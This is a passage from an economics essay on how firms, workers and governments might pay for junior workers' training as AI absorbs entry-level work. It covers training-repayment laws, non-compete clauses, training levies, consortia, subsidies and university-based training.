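Both states are about to restrict these contracts. California's ban originally applied to contracts signed from January 2026. In September 2026 the governor signed an amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026), that limits the ban to contracts signed from 1 January 2027. Rosenquist, in *California's TRAP Reset*, warned employers that workers may still sue on other grounds in 2026.

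New York's governor signed the Trapped at Work Act in December 2025. Paglialonga and Piccigallo explain that two months later she signed an amendment delaying it by a year. It takes effect on 19 December 2026, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026).

Each state makes an exception for what it calls a transferable credential. California limits the term to a degree from an accredited outside institution that the worker doesn't need for her current job. New York's wider definition, in the amendment as introduced (New York State Assembly, 2026), covers any degree, licence or certificate that employers in the industry widely recognise, but excludes training in the employer's own systems. In both states, the agreement must be separate from the employment contract, and the debt can't exceed what the firm spent and must shrink over the period the worker agreed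 to stay. The firm can't collect if it dismisses her, unless the dismissal is for misconduct.

This is close to Becker's rule. A firm may ask a worker to repay the cost of general training, but must bear the risk of teaching skills that only it can use.

But the exceptions don't fit a junior who learns on the job. New York's exception covers tuition, fees and materials, so the firm in the running example could recover at most the instructor's 12, and only if the lessons led to a recognised credential. The exception also doesn't apply if the firm requires the course as a condition of the job, so a trucking firm that hires people who can't yet drive a truck probably couldn't use it. California's separate exception for state-approved apprenticeships looks more useful, because the law doesn't limit it to tuition.

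### Clauses that bar workers from joining competitors

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a competitor for some time after she leaves. It makes a general skill partly firm-specific, because the employers who would pay most for the skill can't hire her. If her best job outside the industry pays 50, the firm can pay her 67.5 for two years and recover the 25 it spent on training without putting her in debt. But nothing forces the firm to raise her pay after that. If it paid her 67.5 for ten years, she would give up 125 in wages, five times the cost of the training.

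In American survey data, Starr (2019), *Consider This*, found that an average level of enforcement of non-compete clauses was associated with 14 per cent more training and 4 per cent lower hourly wages than no enforcement. Firms paid for most of the extra training, which taught new or better skills. Less-educated workers lost more pay than others. On a wage of 80, a 4 per cent cut is 3.2 a year, so repaying a gap of 25 would take almost eight years. Wages were higher where the law made enforcement depend on workers getting something in return for signing.

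Evidence from workers who sign non-compete agreements makes the case for them look weaker on training but stronger on pay. *Do Non-Compete Agreements Help or Hurt Workers?* (Gopal, Li and Rawling, 2026) followed Americans who were in their thirties when a survey first asked them about the agreements. Signing one raised pay by almost 10 per cent at first and by about 5 per cent after six years, and people stayed in the job about 6 per cent longer. Formal training didn't increase. Gopal and colleagues think firms may have given more informal training, which would explain why the higher pay lasted, but they didn't observe any.

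The two results on pay are compatible. People who sign non-competes may ask for more money first or be moving to better employers, whereas Starr studied how strictly the law enforces the clauses. Evidence from Hawaii, which banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, is consistent with Starr's result. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues found that job mobility rose by 11 per cent and new hires' wages by 4 per cent after the ban.

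The clauses' effect on juniors is less clear. In the model by Gopal and colleagues, the clauses encourage training when workers can afford to wait for their reward. When workers can't wait, firms use the clauses mainly to reduce turnover, and won't train more if these workers also have less to gain from training. A junior lawyer falls between the two cases, because she can't live on 10 for a year but could gain a lot from training.

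Whether employers can use non-competes now depends on the state. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in 2024 that would have banned nearly all of them, but federal judges blocked it a few weeks before it took effect. In September 2025 the commission voted to drop its appeals and pursue individual employers instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). It formally withdrew the rule in February 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026). California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban non-competes, and Washington will follow in 2027, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). Washington's law will also apply to some agreements to repay signing or retention bonuses, according to Cooley's *What Employers Should Know About Washington's New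 Ban on Noncompete Agreements* (2026).

Some employers instead threaten to dismiss new hires who accept a job elsewhere. Private-equity firms recruit banks' new analysts very early, sometimes before they have started work, for jobs that begin a year or two later. In June 2025 JPMorgan told its incoming analysts that it would dismiss anyone who accepted another job before joining or in the first 18 months. The bank was concerned about conflicts of interest as well as its training costs, because an analyst might work on a deal involving her next employer.

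The threat doesn't let the bank recover money from people who leave, and an analyst can avoid it by waiting until the nineteenth month. The threat helps the bank only if her work in those 18 months is worth more than her pay and training cost. If AI does much of that work, keeping her for 18 months could prolong the bank's loss.

### Levies and consortia

A training levy charges every employer and returns the money to those that train, so a firm that poaches trained workers has already helped pay for training. Suppose an occupation needs one new trainee a year for every 30 trained workers. At a wage of 80 each, those workers earn 2,400 in total, so a levy of about 1 per cent of their pay would cover the trainee's gap of 25. Employers pay the levy, but workers may bear part of the cost through lower wages, as they can with other payroll taxes.

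Britain's apprenticeship levy, which began in April 2017, takes 0.5 per cent of an employer's pay bill above £3 million. Employers can spend the money on teaching and assessing apprentices but not on their wages. In the example, 0.5 per cent of 2,400 is 12, which covers the instructor's fee but leaves 13 unpaid. Britain also lets employers pay first-year apprentices less than the ordinary minimum wage. If a similar rule lowered the wage floor in the example from 35 to 22, the firm would break even. This works only if 35 is a legal minimum rather than the amount the trainee needs to live on.

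After the levy began, the number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in the academic year 2016–17 to about 376,000 in 2017–18. Stricter rules on what counted as an apprenticeship came in at around the same time, so the levy isn't the only possible cause. The levy also gave large employers a reason to relabel courses for their existing managers as apprenticeships, so they could get some of their money back. Since January 2026 the government has stopped funding new master's-level apprenticeships for most people aged 22 and over. This leaves more money for school-leavers but removes funding for many graduates entering law and accountancy, where the main professional apprenticeships are at that level.

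Garicano suggests in Silicon Continent that competitors could set up training consortia and share the costs. If five firms train one person together, each pays 5 instead of 25, and it matters less which of them she later works for. But if whichever firm employs her has to pay her 80 for work worth 80, none of them recovers its 5, and each would do better to stay out of the consortium and hire her afterwards.

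A consortium can work where firms already pay trained workers less than they produce. If a trained worker earns the going wage of 75 for work worth 80, her employer makes 5 a year, and the group recovers the 25 it spent on her training in five years as long as she stays with a member. Firms outside the group can still hire her without having paid. American competition law generally forbids members from preventing this by agreeing to hold down pay or not to hire each other's staff. A levy avoids some of these problems by making every firm contribute.

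### Subsidies and deadweight

A government can cover the gap of 25. Garicano's example is Singapore's SkillsFuture, a national training programme that he says refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training. How much this would cover depends on which wages count. If the refund applied to the trainee's pay for the whole year, it would be worth 31.5, which is more than enough. If it applied only to the hours she spends in lessons, which are 8/60 of her working time, it would be worth 4.2.

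Garicano also proposes partnerships in which public money helps pay for shortened apprenticeships and firms promise domestic jobs in return. Rayo mentions grants and loans, noting that either the apprentice or society must bear the cost. A loan of 25 would let a trainee live on a wage of 10 if rent were the only obstacle. If a wage of 10 is illegal, she would have to pay the firm the 25 as a fee, which might legally count as a way around the minimum wage.

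Some of the subsidy will pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, which economists call deadweight. Suppose the government pays a grant of 25 for each of 100 trainees, and firms would have trained 60 of them without it. The government spends 2,500 and gets 40 extra trainees, at 62.5 each. If firms would have trained 90 of them anyway, each extra trainee costs 250. Firms keep the grants for the trainees they would have trained anyway, so that money isn't wasted as it would be on a useless course, but taxpayers could have used it for something else.

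Deadweight can be hard to see when a subsidy changes the timing of training. From 1998 the Netherlands gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. The economists Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found that workers just over 40 then received training 15 to 20 per cent more often than those just under 40. This gap overstates how much training the deduction added, because it arose mainly from training that was delayed until workers turned 40.

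Much of a subsidy for short courses on AI tools would probably pay for training that would happen anyway, because many firms already run such courses and AI companies give them away. That share should be lowest in jobs where AI has taken over so much of the juniors' work that firms have stopped training. In the running example, a firm whose trainee could produce 57 trains her without a subsidy, while one whose trainee could produce 30 doesn't. Governments can't easily tell the two firms apart, and the first has an incentive to claim that its trainee could produce only 30.

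A subsidy could avoid this by paying only for trainees beyond the number a firm took on in the past. But firms that were growing anyway would collect the grant, and those that had kept training through the slump would get nothing. A fixed grant would also become too small as AI improved. If the trainee could produce only 15 instead of 30, the gap would grow from 25 to 40, and a grant of 25 would no longer be enough to get a firm to train her.

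### Moving early training into universities

Rayo thinks it may be more reasonable to change what universities teach than to make apprentices or taxpayers pay for longer training at work. Part of the attraction is that many governments already lend students money for degrees, but seldom for training at work. A university also doesn't lose its investment when a graduate takes a job elsewhere.

An extra year at university would be expensive, though. A full-time student would produce nothing that year, so she would need 47, made up of 35 to live on and 12 for teaching. The same year at a firm leaves a gap of only 25. Replacing part of an existing degree would be much cheaper. Garicano would teach students to diagnose errors in AI models, infer causes from data, track versions of their work, and understand a particular industry. Rayo puts more weight on principles that apply to many kinds of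 work, since these help people direct AI and judge what it produces.

However, much of what a junior needs to learn is tacit. A student can read about negotiation, but a junior who sits in on one sees when her boss stops talking. A reader who commented on Garicano's essay argued that the skills teachers can define and mark clearly are the easiest to teach and also the ones AI replaces best. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimated a lower return to schooling in occupations exposed to AI, which would fit this argument.

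Medical students learn on hospital wards before they qualify. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, then helps teaching hospitals pay for new doctors' salaries and supervision. Law schools and engineering departments could also send students on longer placements. But a student in a law office takes up a lawyer's time, just as a junior does. If AI already reviews the contracts that the student could have reviewed in return, the university or the government would have to pay for that time.
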